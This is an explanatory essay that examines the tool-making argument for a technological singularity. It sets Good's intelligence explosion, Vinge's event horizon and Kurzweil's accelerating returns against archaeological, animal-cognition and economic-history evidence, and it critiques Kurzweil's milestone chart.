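# The tool-making argument for a technological singularity: what it claims and where it is weak

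## What is the tool-making argument for a singularity?

A technological singularity is a proposed future point at which technical change becomes so fast, or so strange, that people's present ways of understanding it fail. Authors differ on whether they mean the speed or the strangeness. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), traces the term to a 1983 opinion article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 2010, the idea was still discussed mostly in popular books, workshops and internet forums. Company leaders now discuss it too. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

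The tool-making argument for a singularity holds that people use tools to make better tools, and so invent faster and faster. It concludes that a machine that could design machines would change the rate of invention in a way no earlier tool did, and that nobody living before then could foresee the result.

A tool-making tool is one that people use to make or improve other tools. A familiar example is the hammerstone, a hard, rounded stone used to strike flakes off another stone until it has an edge. Another is the lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutter. A machinist can use one lathe to cut the screw of a second, and with care the second will cut more accurately than the first. In software, programmers routinely use one version of a compiler to build the next. A compiler is a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a processor can run. The inventor and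 futurist Kurzweil (2004) describes the same pattern for computers as a whole in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computer workstations, which filled in many details of the next generation's design, and sent the result to automated factories.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Some tools serve to make other tools.
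2. Such tools raised the rate of invention.
3. A machine that designs machines is the next tool of this kind, and the strongest.
4. People living before such a point could not foresee what came after it.
5. So a break in history lies ahead.

This argument is a composite. The writers usually cited for it each supply some of the steps, and some of them reject others. Nobody disputes step 1. Step 2 is a claim about history, step 3 about machines, and step 4 about what observers can know. Step 5 is supposed to follow from the rest, but whether it does depends largely on what "break" means.

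### Better tools, sooner

The closest published version of steps 1 and 2 is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Under this law, the more capable methods produced by one stage of an evolutionary process are used to create the next stage, so the process speeds up. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output raises its own later speed. Kurzweil applies the law to living things as well as machines, and treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

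Technology "goes beyond mere tool making", he writes, because people use the tools from each round to make the next, and keep a record of every stage. He thinks this separates human technology from the tool making of other species. A chimpanzee can strip a twig to fish for termites, for example, but the twig doesn't help it make a better one.

Kurzweil adds a second loop, in which people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the growth rate itself goes up. His evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his reading, the computing speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

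No single method can sustain such growth forever, and Kurzweil does not think one has to. Each method follows an S-curve: growth is slow at first, then rapid, then levels off as the method matures. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By around 1960, Kurzweil notes, transistors already had a strong niche in portable radios, and growth continued with them. He expects such successors because research money moves to the next method as the old one matures. That gives people a reason to look for a successor but does not guarantee that they will find one, and the law holds only if they find one every time.

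This leads to his famous estimate that, if the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will contain roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years. (Using each decade's opening rate instead of its closing one halves the total.) The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has directly measured a "year of progress", and the doubling is based on lists of historical milestones that have problems of their own.

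### A machine that designs machines

Step 3 is older than Kurzweil's law. According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959.

The most quoted version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the outcome would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good expected people to build the first such machine more or less in their own image,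 out of artificial neural circuitry. Machines would design all the later ones, and he didn't try to predict how: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. People often drop that condition when they repeat the line.

Chalmers gives part of the argument for why a machine that is better than people at designing machines would lead to an explosion. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any person. It is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it designs. If every machine does what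 it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

The argument establishes a sequence of improving machines, but not the size of each improvement. An explosion requires improvements that do not shrink too quickly. If the second machine were 10 percent better than the first, the third 1 percent better than the second, the fourth 0.1 percent better than the third, and so on, even infinitely many improvements would yield a total gain of only about 11 percent over the first machine.

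Chalmers splits the argument into three premises so that a critic can say which one fails. The first is that there will be AI at the human level. The second is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after. The third is that AI will then reach a level as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. All three carry the clause "absent defeaters", by which he means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems: a disaster, active prevention, or disinclination. The premises also assume that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured and compared across systems, which he grants people might question.

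More recent writers divide the loop into parts that run at different speeds. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, separates loops in software, chip technology and chip production. These differ in generation time, the time from one tool to the better tool made with it. Generation time is shortest for software, where each round means training a new model, and longest for chip production, where it means building new chip factories. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first and the production loop last, so "a machine that designs machines" may speed up some parts of the chain years before others.

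*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) centres its case on an analogy between ways of finding out what works, in which generation time also changes. Under natural selection, living things find out by surviving or failing to, so "the world acts as its own simulator". People can simulate what-ifs in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. Vinge thinks that machines able to run those simulations much faster would make a world as unlike the human past as humans are unlike the lower animals.

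The analogy is good, but it is a weak basis for a forecast because it has only one completed transition, from natural selection to thought, from which Vinge projects a second. He doesn't estimate how much a faster simulator would help with problems that require building something and testing whether it works.

Vinge also rejects the word "tool", which step 3 depends on. In his view, people could no more treat Good's ultraintelligent machine as their tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee could treat a person as one. He also does not limit greater-than-human intelligence to machines in the ordinary sense. His routes to it include large computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

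Vinge also considered how the singularity might fail to happen. In that case, he wrote in 1993, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. On this view, automated design could lead to runaway progress, and even ordinary progress would stall without it. In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2005) listed symptoms of such a failure, including large software projects that fail and software too weak to support radical hardware research. He sketched a future in which legacy software had built up over thousands of years.

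### The point beyond which

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, the mathematician Ulam recalls a conversation with his friend von Neumann about how technology kept accelerating and ways of living kept changing. He writes that this seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue.

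That is one sentence in a long memoir, and the wording is Ulam's, although Kurzweil and others print it as a quotation from von Neumann. The sentence before it describes von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that people's curiosity might turn elsewhere. Neither sentence mentions thinking machines or tools that make tools. Vinge also remarked that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind. Vinge thought that without superhuman intelligence, such progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

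A page later, Ulam describes how von Neumann used his huge knowledge of history to think about the future, and calls this "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known, and a singularity is a point that the extension cannot pass through. The two remarks may be unrelated, but read together they suggest a limit on extrapolation more than an explosion.

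That is close to how Vinge explained his choice of word in 2005. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. He compared the coming change to fire, agriculture and the printing press, but decided that the rise of humankind among the animals was probably the closest comparison. Someone who accepts that comparison has little use for step 2, because the record of earlier tools covers the wrong kind of event. Vinge also claimed that what lies beyond the singularity is unknowable in principle, and the replies to that claim concern step 4 more than tools.

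### What kind of break?

"Break" in step 5 could mean several shapes of curve. Suppose a single number could measure how good a workshop's tools are, and that it is now 100.

*Exponential growth* is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. At 10 percent a year, 100 becomes 110, then 121, then 133, and the number doubles about every seven years for as long as the growth lasts. It never reaches infinity, and no year on the curve is special, though one may seem to be. Kurzweil points out that the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew by the same percentage in the same amount of time, from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and the growth was conspicuous.

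In *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage growth rate rises with the level reached, so the formula goes to infinity at a finite date. Suppose the workshop's number doubles in two years. Better tools make better tools sooner, so it doubles again in one year, then in six months, then in three, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, so the formula has no finite value at the end of the fourth year. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. It is a property of the formula and doesn't mean that anything real has to become infinite.

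Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an argument he finds in a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. The assumption is that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once computers are the designers, each doubling also makes the designers twice as fast, so their next two years of work take half as much calendar time. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers says that physics would stop the series somewhere, but he thinks it could go far beyond human capacity first. Yudkowsky has since marked his essay obsolete.

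A *change of rate* is a lasting rise or fall in the speed of growth. For example, a score for tools that has been rising by 2 points a year might start rising by 10, giving yearly values of 98, 100, 110 and 120. On a graph, the line gets steeper at 100 but doesn't jump.

A *discontinuity* is a jump far above the earlier trend, and forecasters often measure it in years of progress at the old rate. If tools that had been gaining 2 points a year gain 60 in one year, that is thirty years of progress. This is still a discontinuity even if gains fall back to 2 points the next year.

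Steps 1 to 3 describe feedback, which can produce exponential growth, hyperbolic growth or a change of rate, depending on how strong it is. None of these steps requires a jump. Kurzweil, who has done the most to popularise the tool-making story, agrees. He defines the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it amounts to a rupture in human history, but adds that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite, though extraordinarily large. In his view, the change looks like a rupture to people with present-day minds. He expects those minds to improve as people merge with their technology, and he thinks that even now people can say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

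### Three conclusions from one story

Proponents thus draw different conclusions from similar ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted proponents into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive |
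| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than most science fiction | Only a mind as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so nobody can predict anything past that point |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and machines shoot far past human ability before they reach physical limits |

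Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. On the strong Event Horizon view, nobody can make that forecast, because it means outguessing a superhuman mind. On the strong Intelligence Explosion view, the forecast is too slow, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. These two views also conflict, because the second predicts that superhuman machines will keep improving themselves, while the first rules out predicting what such machines will do.

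The explosion school's strong claim depends mainly on each improvement triggering "more than one" further improvement on average, an idea Yudkowsky borrows from nuclear fission. If the average were 0.9, a hundred improvements would lead to 900 more, and then the chain would stop. If it were above 1.0, the chain would keep growing until something outside it got in the way.

The division is a problem for the five-step argument, which combines the history of tools from Accelerating Change, the machine designer from Intelligence Explosion, and the unpredictable future from Event Horizon. In modest form the three are compatible, and they support the modest conclusion that we should expect faster change and some surprises. The dramatic conclusion requires choosing among them. If the old curve simply continues, people can use it to forecast, which puts step 4 in doubt. If machine designers set off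 a runaway process, the pace at which people developed hammerstones and lathes is a poor guide to the pace to come, and step 2 loses much of its value as evidence.

The gap between the smooth curve and the runaway depends partly on modelling choices. Sandberg's survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, examines the equations behind Kurzweil's law. In these equations, computing resources help knowledge grow, while the resources themselves grow exponentially on a fixed schedule. Knowledge therefore grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date. Sandberg asks why growing knowledge should not increase the resources too, and notes that with any such feedback, Kurzweil's equations also reach infinity at a finite date.

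In the same survey, Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" found in the literature. They include accelerating change, intelligence explosion and prediction horizon (the point beyond which an observer's forecasts stop being useful), and he agrees that these three are the main groupings. He also lists self-improving technology, where better technology allows faster development of better technology. This is the tool-making argument without the thinking machine, and it needs only steps 1 and 2. A quite different meaning is the inflexion point of an S-curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Another is a shift to a new form of organisation, and in the economist Robin Hanson's version, several singularities have already happened. The list also includes infinite progress in finite time, though Sandberg finds few people, if any, who think it plausible. He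 complains that the word "singularity" has nevertheless led critics to assume that infinite progress is the claim, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

Among the announcements of the past two years, Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* gives the tool-making argument in its current form. He argues that the tools AI companies have already built will help them build better AI systems, and calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI. Robots that build other robots would add another loop. He writes that the takeoff has started, but also that progress is "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Much like Kurzweil, he accepts the feedback but does not claim a sudden break. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) places the world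 in the early stages of the singularity. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the speech in October to economists, bankers and policymakers. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silicon Valley's leaders see a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. Chalmers calls this the loose sense of "singularity". His core sense is Good's intelligence explosion, and his strict sense is speed and intelligence going to infinity.

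By Good's standard, the loop was still open in the summer of 2026 because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, as Axios noted in August. AI had, however, begun to take over parts of the research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", and an exponential curve has no special date.

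## Did earlier tools for making tools speed up invention?

Step 2 of the tool-making argument is a claim about history, so historical cases can test it. If it is right, people should begin to invent faster soon after a new kind of tool-making tool appears, and the faster pace should last. A temporary burst of new devices would not be enough. In addition, no other change in the same period should explain the speed-up equally well.

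Nobody has a count of inventions that reaches back to the Stone Age, so researchers use imperfect stand-ins, such as the number of techniques used to make a tool, the number of patents, or how much an economy produced from its land and labour.

### Hammerstones and handaxes

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. Their makers broke flakes off larger stones with a hammerstone or against an anvil. Oldowan tools first appear about 2.6 million years ago. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (Snyder, Reeves and Tennie, 2022) describes this kind of percussion as the central component of Oldowan technology. Acheulean handaxes, stones flaked on both faces into a rough teardrop, came later. People were still making them to much the same design more than a million years after the first ones.

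The archaeologists Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for when toolmaking began to show cumulative culture, meaning skills that people improve over generations until nobody could invent them alone in one lifetime. They measured complexity by counting how many of 33 techniques appeared in each published description of how people made a tool. The techniques, listed in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023), include striking with a hard hammer, turning the stone between blows, heating it so that it flakes more easily, and pressing flakes off instead of striking them. Each technique counted only once, so a knapper (someone who makes stone tools by flaking) who repeated one technique a hundred times would score one.

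To estimate how high a score toolmakers could reach without inherited know-how, they also scored five kinds of toolmaking by non-human primates and five technologies from flaking experiments. Some of the experiments used people who had never made stone tools, and others used randomised blows. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that this baseline ran from 1 to 6 steps. Stone tools made between 3.3 and 1.8 million years ago stayed within that range. Those made between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago took 4 to 7 steps, barely exceeding it. Later tools took 5 to 18 steps.

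The clear rise therefore came about 2.7 million years, or more than 100,000 generations, after the first tool-making tools. Judging roughly by the top of each range, toolmakers added one technique to their most elaborate sequences in that period and eleven in the 600,000 years since. The rate seems to have increased, but far too late for the hammerstone alone to have caused it.

The size of the delay is uncertain. It is 2 million years if it starts with the Oldowan instead of Lomekwi, and the end point can move too. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige's doctoral thesis (2022), compared some 1,200 collections of stone tools with primate technologies and random flaking, and found that toolmakers exceeded what random flaking would produce by about 2 million years ago. Paige was less sure when accumulation sped up. The best-supported dates fell within the last million years, but this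 could be due to dating errors or to the larger number of recent sites, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare, elaborate tool. The later dataset has no sites from Asia, South America or West Africa. Even the combination most favourable to the argument, Oldowan tools at 2.6 million years ago and Paige's earlier threshold, leaves a gap of 600,000 years.

The number of techniques may also be the wrong measure of complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* measures how much the parts of a task depend on one another. By that measure, Oldowan flaking has four nested levels of action and late Acheulean flaking has six, because the later knapper had to prepare the striking surface before each important blow. Handaxes with similar outlines can therefore have been made by different methods. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes knappers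 at Jaljulia, Israel, striking a further, planned flake from handaxes, and treats this as possible evidence of cumulative culture. But these examples come from late in the Acheulean, so they do little to shorten the delay.

One likely reason for the delay is that the flakes made with a hammerstone don't help make a better hammerstone. Almost any hard, rounded cobble will do. Some of the techniques on the checklist come closer to a feedback loop. Knappers can use a stone edge to shape antler or wood into a softer hammer or a punch, then use that to strike finer stone edges. Step 1 of the argument is true of any hammerstone, but step 2 requires tools whose products feed back into toolmaking, a much smaller class.

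### Crows that use a tool to get a tool

Some researchers have suggested that using one tool on another was the mental leap that began human technology. Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2007) showed in *Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows* that these crows can also use one tool on another.

Researchers caught seven wild crows on the island of Maré, in New Caledonia, and put meat in a hole 15 centimetres deep. An 18-centimetre stick, long enough to reach the meat, lay behind the bars of a box, too far in for a crow's bill. A second box held a stone. In front of the boxes was a 5-centimetre stick, too short for the hole but long enough to drag out the other stick. The boxes stood 1.75 metres from the meat, so a crow had to fetch the long stick with the short one and then carry the long one to the hole.

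Six of the seven crows began by using the short stick to try to reach the long one. Four got the meat on their first trial, and the others on their fifth, nineteenth and twenty-third. The crows had practised parts of the task beforehand, but not using one stick on another. Their probing didn't seem random, since all seven tried the box holding the long stick before the box holding the stone. Taylor and colleagues compare these results with an earlier test of the same kind, in which five of six gorillas and three of five orangutans used one tool on another in their first trial.

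When the researchers swapped the sticks, so that the useful one lay free, all six crows in that test first pushed it into the box that held the useless one, but they soon stopped. Taylor and colleagues attribute the mistake to habit and take the quick correction as a sign that the birds understood what the sticks were for.

In more than three years of watching crows on Maré, the researchers had never seen one use a tool to fetch another in the wild. New Caledonian crows are skilled toolmakers, but their technology has not improved at a runaway pace. The experiment is a limited test of step 2, because the crows used a tool to fetch the long stick, not to improve it. But it does count against the idea that the mental leap to using tools on tools was enough to speed up invention. An animal can be able to use tools on tools but have little reason to do it, or no way to pass on what it gains.

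### Machines that made machines

Machine tools are a better case for the argument because they can make parts for other machine tools. In the late 1790s, the London engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe for cutting screws. A long master screw, geared to the turning metal, moved the cutter along at a steady rate, so the regularity of the new thread depended on the master screw rather than the worker's hand. Once a machinist had corrected the errors in the new screw, it could serve as the master in the next lathe.

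Karl Marx saw the importance of using machines to build machines almost a century before Good wrote about machines designing machines. *'Glorious Times'* (MacLeod and Nuvolari, 2009) summarises his account, in which craftsmen built the first industrial machines by hand and manufacturers only later used machines to build them. Marx thought this second stage, which he dated in England from about 1850, gave modern industry its own technical foundation and made growth self-sustaining.

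The economic historian Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, explained how such a loop could operate in the United States. At first, firms made the machines they needed. As demand grew, some firms specialised in making machines, and then others specialised in the tools that machine makers used. They could specialise because industries with very different products needed the same metalworking operations, such as turning, drilling and grinding. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. A machine-tool maker who solved a problem for one customer could sell the solution to the next. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, describes the result as a pool of knowledge held by the toolmaking industry as a whole.

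Rosenberg's footnotes give many examples. Thomas Blanchard's lathe for shaping gunstocks also made lasts, the foot-shaped blocks on which shoemakers build shoes. In 1878 Albert Pope made his first bicycles in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut, and a sewing-machine company in Coventry had made some of England's first bicycles a decade earlier. Locomotive builders made crankpins on lathes that toolmakers had developed for bicycle wheel hubs. Many American factories that made only bicycles in 1900 were making mainly cars by 1905. The car industry became the machine-tool makers' largest customer, buying a quarter or more of their output.

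This is good evidence that the mechanism in step 2 exists, but weaker evidence that it set the pace of invention. Gunmakers, textile mills and bicycle makers wanted machines first, and the toolmakers grew by supplying them. Rosenberg also points out that specialised machine makers appeared in the United States at the same time as the national railway network. Before about 1840, moving heavy machinery cost so much that most makers sold only to nearby customers.

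The historian A. E. Musson accepted the general mechanism but objected to part of this account. He argued that machine making was already well established as an independent industry in Britain by the 1840s, when Rosenberg says it was only emerging in America, and that Britain kept its technical lead in several branches until at least the 1860s. MacLeod and Nuvolari conclude from their study of patents that mechanical engineering was the main source of technical progress in early industrial Britain.

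The industry was still small at the end of that period. In 1851 it employed only 3.21 percent of British manufacturing workers, and 457 of its 677 firms had fewer than ten men. Its workforce had grown by more than 9 percent a year over the previous decade, faster than that of any other industry. A small industry can have a large effect if it equips all the others, but these figures suggest that much of the effect came after 1850.

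### When English productivity began to grow

If machine tools started the acceleration, productivity should have been flat, or growing at a steady rate, until they arrived. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 and found that it began to grow around 1600, two centuries before Maudslay's lathe.

Their method relies on the link between wages and population. With a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less to output, so wages fall as the population grows. In its simplest form, the relation is

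w = φ + a − αl

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l that of the number of workers, a that of productivity, and φ a constant. The number α measures how steeply wages fall as workers become more plentiful. Suppose α is one half. If a plague then kills half the workers, wages rise by about 41 percent, although nobody has invented anything. The Black Death of 1348 was a shock of this kind, and the economists used it to estimate α. Any movement in wages that the size of the population does not explain they then count as a change in productivity.

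Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. After that, wages and population began to rise together, which could not have happened without growth in productivity.

The size of the later speed-up depends heavily on the model. Bouscasse and colleagues give three versions, with these average growth rates per decade:

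| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added, importance of land held constant | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, importance of land falling after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

They prefer the last version. Coal-fired steam engines replaced human and animal muscle, which needed land for food, so the economy could grow without running short of farmland. In that version, much of the growth of the Industrial Revolution came from escaping the limits of land, and less came from rising productivity. Productivity doubles in about 140 years if it grows 5 percent a decade, and in about 45 years if it grows 16 percent.

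The economists estimated the first break in the table from the data, allowing any date between 1550 and 1800, and found strong support for 1600. They set the second break at 1810 themselves to represent the Industrial Revolution, so its closeness to the date of Maudslay's lathe is not independent evidence of the lathe's effect.

Machine tools therefore came after the first rise and cannot have caused it. They came around the time of the second and may have contributed to it. The preferred estimate could understate their contribution, because if machine tools make looms cheaper, mill owners buy more looms, and the model counts those as capital, not productivity. The estimate could also overstate their contribution, because productivity here is whatever the model leaves unexplained, which includes the effects of trade, institutions and colonial exploitation as well as invention.

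Bouscasse and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the rise around 1600, including the Reformation, the end of feudalism, the growth of overseas trade, and printing with movable type. The printing press helped people record and copy what they knew, but it is weak support for step 2 because it doesn't make tools and had been spreading across Europe since 1450, about 150 years before the rise. If everything that helps inventors counted as a tool-making tool, step 2 would be nearly impossible to refute.

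### More people and better teaching

Population growth alone could account for some of the speed-up. England had 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860. Even if people had been no more inventive in 1860 than in 1740, there would have been more than three times as many inventions a year. People also lived closer together. London grew from 55,000 inhabitants in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, which made it much easier for a craftsman to see what others were doing. Economists have applied the same reasoning to the world's population.

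The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known argument that numbers matter for technology, in a 2004 paper on Tasmania. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, and some thousands of years later the islanders stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Henrich explained this with a model of copying. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. The average change in skill per generation is

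−L + S(0.58 + ln N)

where L is the typical loss in copying, S is how much people's results vary, and N is the number of learners. Skill rises when N is large enough to make the total positive, and decays when it is not. If L is seven times S, the break-even population is about 600. If a harder skill makes L eight times S, the figure is about 1,700. A shrinking or newly isolated population would lose its hardest skills first.

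On this account, people can have tool-making tools and still lose technology, because they can lose the knowledge of how to use those tools. The evidence from Tasmania is disputed. Dwight Read, another anthropologist, replied in 2006 that the islanders' tools were adequate for the place they lived in, and that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on their surroundings than on their numbers. The result also depends on how complexity is defined. When *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* defines it by how tightly the parts of a skill depend on one another, population plays a much smaller role in the models. Some laboratory experiments support an effect of group size, as *Complexity and technological evolution* notes, but they test whether groups can maintain a complex technology, not whether technology grows more complex over time.

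Teaching fits the timing of the Stone Age evidence better than hammerstones do. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, cumulative culture first shows up between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when toolmakers began to produce things that are very hard to learn to make just by watching. One example is a stone blade fixed to a handle, known as a hafted tool, which often needs an adhesive that the maker also has to prepare. In modern experiments, learners struggle with late Acheulean techniques unless someone instructs them. This doesn't show that better teaching came first, since tools that were harder to make would also have given people more reason to teach.

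Technology can also advance without unusually clever inventors. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues that a population with fairly weak individual intelligence can produce things no single genius could, by inventing and selecting ideas over many generations. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse versions. If this is right, the rate of invention depends at least as much on how many people are improving a thing, and how well they pass on the improvements, as on their tools.

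### A loop with missing parts

A proponent can accept nearly all of this and reply that a feedback loop may need several parts in place before it speeds up. Hammerstones were one part, and teaching, language, larger brains and control of fire may have been others. On this view, the parts took 2.7 million years to assemble.

There is some evidence for such a slow loop. Early toolmakers used stone edges to get at meat and marrow, and ASU News describes how that way of living may have led to changes in brain size and lifespan that prepared the way for cumulative culture. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* reviews studies in which researchers taught modern people to make Acheulean tools. People with stronger connections in a region at the front of the brain did better, and the training changed the structure of related areas. If such differences were partly inherited, and if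 good toolmakers had more surviving children, tools and brains would have improved each other. Natural selection would have set the pace of that loop, which would explain why it was so slow.

American machine makers are a more recent example. They had machine tools before 1840, but freight was too expensive for them to sell specialised machines over a wide enough area to make a living from them. Railways removed that obstacle within a few decades.

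The reply is reasonable as history, but it makes the argument much weaker as a forecast. If a tool-making tool can exist for decades or millions of years before the other parts are in place, its arrival is little evidence of when invention will speed up. Someone watching Oldowan knappers 2 million years ago could have known that hammerstones were over a million years old and still had no way to tell whether the speed-up was near. To forecast from such a loop, a proponent has to name the remaining parts in advance and give evidence that they are in place. Otherwise the reply fits any delay, and no past case could count against step 2. A machine that designs machines could be the last missing part, or, like the hammerstone, it could arrive long before other necessary parts that nobody has yet identified.

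## Does the historical record show steady acceleration?

A proponent of the tool-making argument could say that individual cases such as hammerstones and lathes are the wrong place to look. If people have always used one round of tools to make the next, the effect should show up in history as a whole, as a single curve that keeps getting steeper. Proponents support this claim with lists of milestones, such as the taming of fire and the invention of the computer, and with estimates of population and economic output at different dates.

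### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots major events in the history of life and technology, with how long ago each happened on the horizontal axis and how long it took for the next one to happen on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points run from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. Those in between fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration.

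Kurzweil chose those events himself, so he also plots fifteen lists of key events from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ in events and dates, so the points scatter more, but they follow the same line. He concludes that the line doesn't depend on his choice of events.

A chart of this kind tends to show a straight line whatever happened in history. Milestones 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, for example, are separated by gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine tenths of the time since the event that opens it, so the points fall on a straight line on logarithmic axes. A chronicler in 1500 could have drawn the same line, ending in his own day, from early farming, the fall of Rome, the spread of cannon and Columbus's landfall in 1492.

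Part of this is arithmetic. If something happened 100 years ago, the next event on the list came at most 100 years later, or it would still be in the future. So no point can lie above the diagonal, where the gap to the next event equals the event's age. A point falls far below the diagonal only if the list includes two events that happened close together long ago, say 90 years apart around 8000 BCE. Short lists of great events rarely include such pairs, because few traces of that time survive and two changes 90 years apart look like one. More recent events, such as the inventions of the telephone and the computer, are easy to list separately. With no points above the diagonal and few far below it, the points will roughly follow it.

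Taken literally, the line also leads to an odd date. If every gap is nine tenths of the time since the event, the gaps shrink to nothing at zero years ago, and the finite-time singularity falls on the day somebody draws the chart. (Kurzweil doesn't use it this way. His date of 2045 depends mainly on trends in computing power.)

Change may well have accelerated, but this chart would look much the same if it hadn't. Using other people's lists removes any bias from Kurzweil's own taste in events, but not the bias of hindsight, because the compilers were all looking back from about the same date. Lists from chroniclers in different centuries would be a better test.

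### How independent are the fifteen lists?

The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected the lists, objected to how Kurzweil used them. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that all the data came from two of his own articles, which used fourteen lists. Two of the fourteen were not independent, because the other twelve had heavily influenced them. The biochemist Paul Boyer had supplied one of the two without dates, which Modis filled in, and the other consisted of Modis's own guesses. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others. Modis adds that some of the data were weak to begin with, such as a list that a biology professor had posted online as a class assignment.

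In the original article, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis explains that he added a list of his own because he needed milestones for the twentieth century, and only Sagan's of the other twelve lists covered it. The recent end of the line, where an approaching singularity would have to show, therefore depends largely on his choice of milestones.

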